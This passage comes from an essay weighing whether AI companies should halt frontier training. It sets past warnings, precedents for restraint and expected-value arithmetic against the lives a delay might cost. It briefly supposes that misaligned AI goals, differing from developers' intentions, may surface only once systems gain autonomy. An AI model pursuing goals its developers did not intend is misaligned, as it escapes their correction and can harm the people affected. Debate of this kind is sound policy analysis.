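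One reply is that smaller accidents will probably come first and serve as a warning. Amodei treats the Hugging Face attack as such a warning and says every frontier company should act as if it had happened to them. This is reasonable, but nobody can count on a clear warning. According to Fortune (2026), misalignment, the risk that a system's goals differ from what its developers intended, may not show until the system has more autonomy. A long period without accidents might mean that the models are safe, or only that they have not yet had enough autonomy to cause one.

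People have also held back technologies before any harm occurred. By 1999 European governments had in effect stopped approving new genetically modified crops, although nobody had shown that the existing ones had hurt anyone. In 2021 Harvard researchers planned a balloon flight in Sweden to prepare for experiments on cooling the planet. The flight would have released no particles, but an advisory committee put it on hold after objections from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people. Neither case is a precedent for a company acting alone, though, because governments stopped the crops and the balloon belonged to a university with nothing to sell.

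The other reply is that a terrible outcome may be very unlikely. If the harm in the example is 500 and the chance of danger is 20%, building now loses 20 on average. Building after a year without bad news would be worthwhile only if the year had more than a 20% chance of exposing the danger if it exists. If the chance of danger is 0.1%, building now gains 99.4 on average, and the risk of disaster hardly affects the decision. People who disagree about stopping AI often disagree about this probability, and the history of CFCs or Vioxx can't resolve that disagreement.

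Still, the objection seriously weakens the hope that companies will stop when the evidence is strong enough. If the worst accident comes without a useful warning, limits have to be in place beforehand, while profits are still growing and the only evidence is a forecast.

### What a stop would cost

The strongest objection to stopping AI development is that it would also lead to deaths. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Unlike DuPont's customers, who could keep their food cold without CFCs, patients waiting for a cure have no substitute.

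Past restraint has sometimes done harm. According to AI Impacts, limits on nuclear power have at times cost countries tens of billions of dollars and caused thousands of deaths a year. Building fewer power stations also meant engineers learned less about building them cheaply and safely. Regulators get little credit when something they approve goes well, so an agency with power over AI training might pause it for too long, as officials did with some pathogen research.

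A halt to training would not take existing models away, so people would lose only the improvements that new models would have brought. That loss could still be enormous. About 60 million people die each year. If new models would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would result in 6 million deaths. With a little over 8 billion people alive, the delay would be expected to save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of a disaster that kills everyone by more than about 0.07 percentage points. Even if new models would prevent every death, the threshold would be only about 0.7 points. Counting future generations as well as people alive now would lower the threshold.

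By this calculation, delay is better only if it reduces the risk. A year's delay could easily do that if every leading company spent it studying its models and improving its security. But if careful companies stop while careless ones continue, the delay may lead to just as many deaths and leave the careless companies ahead.
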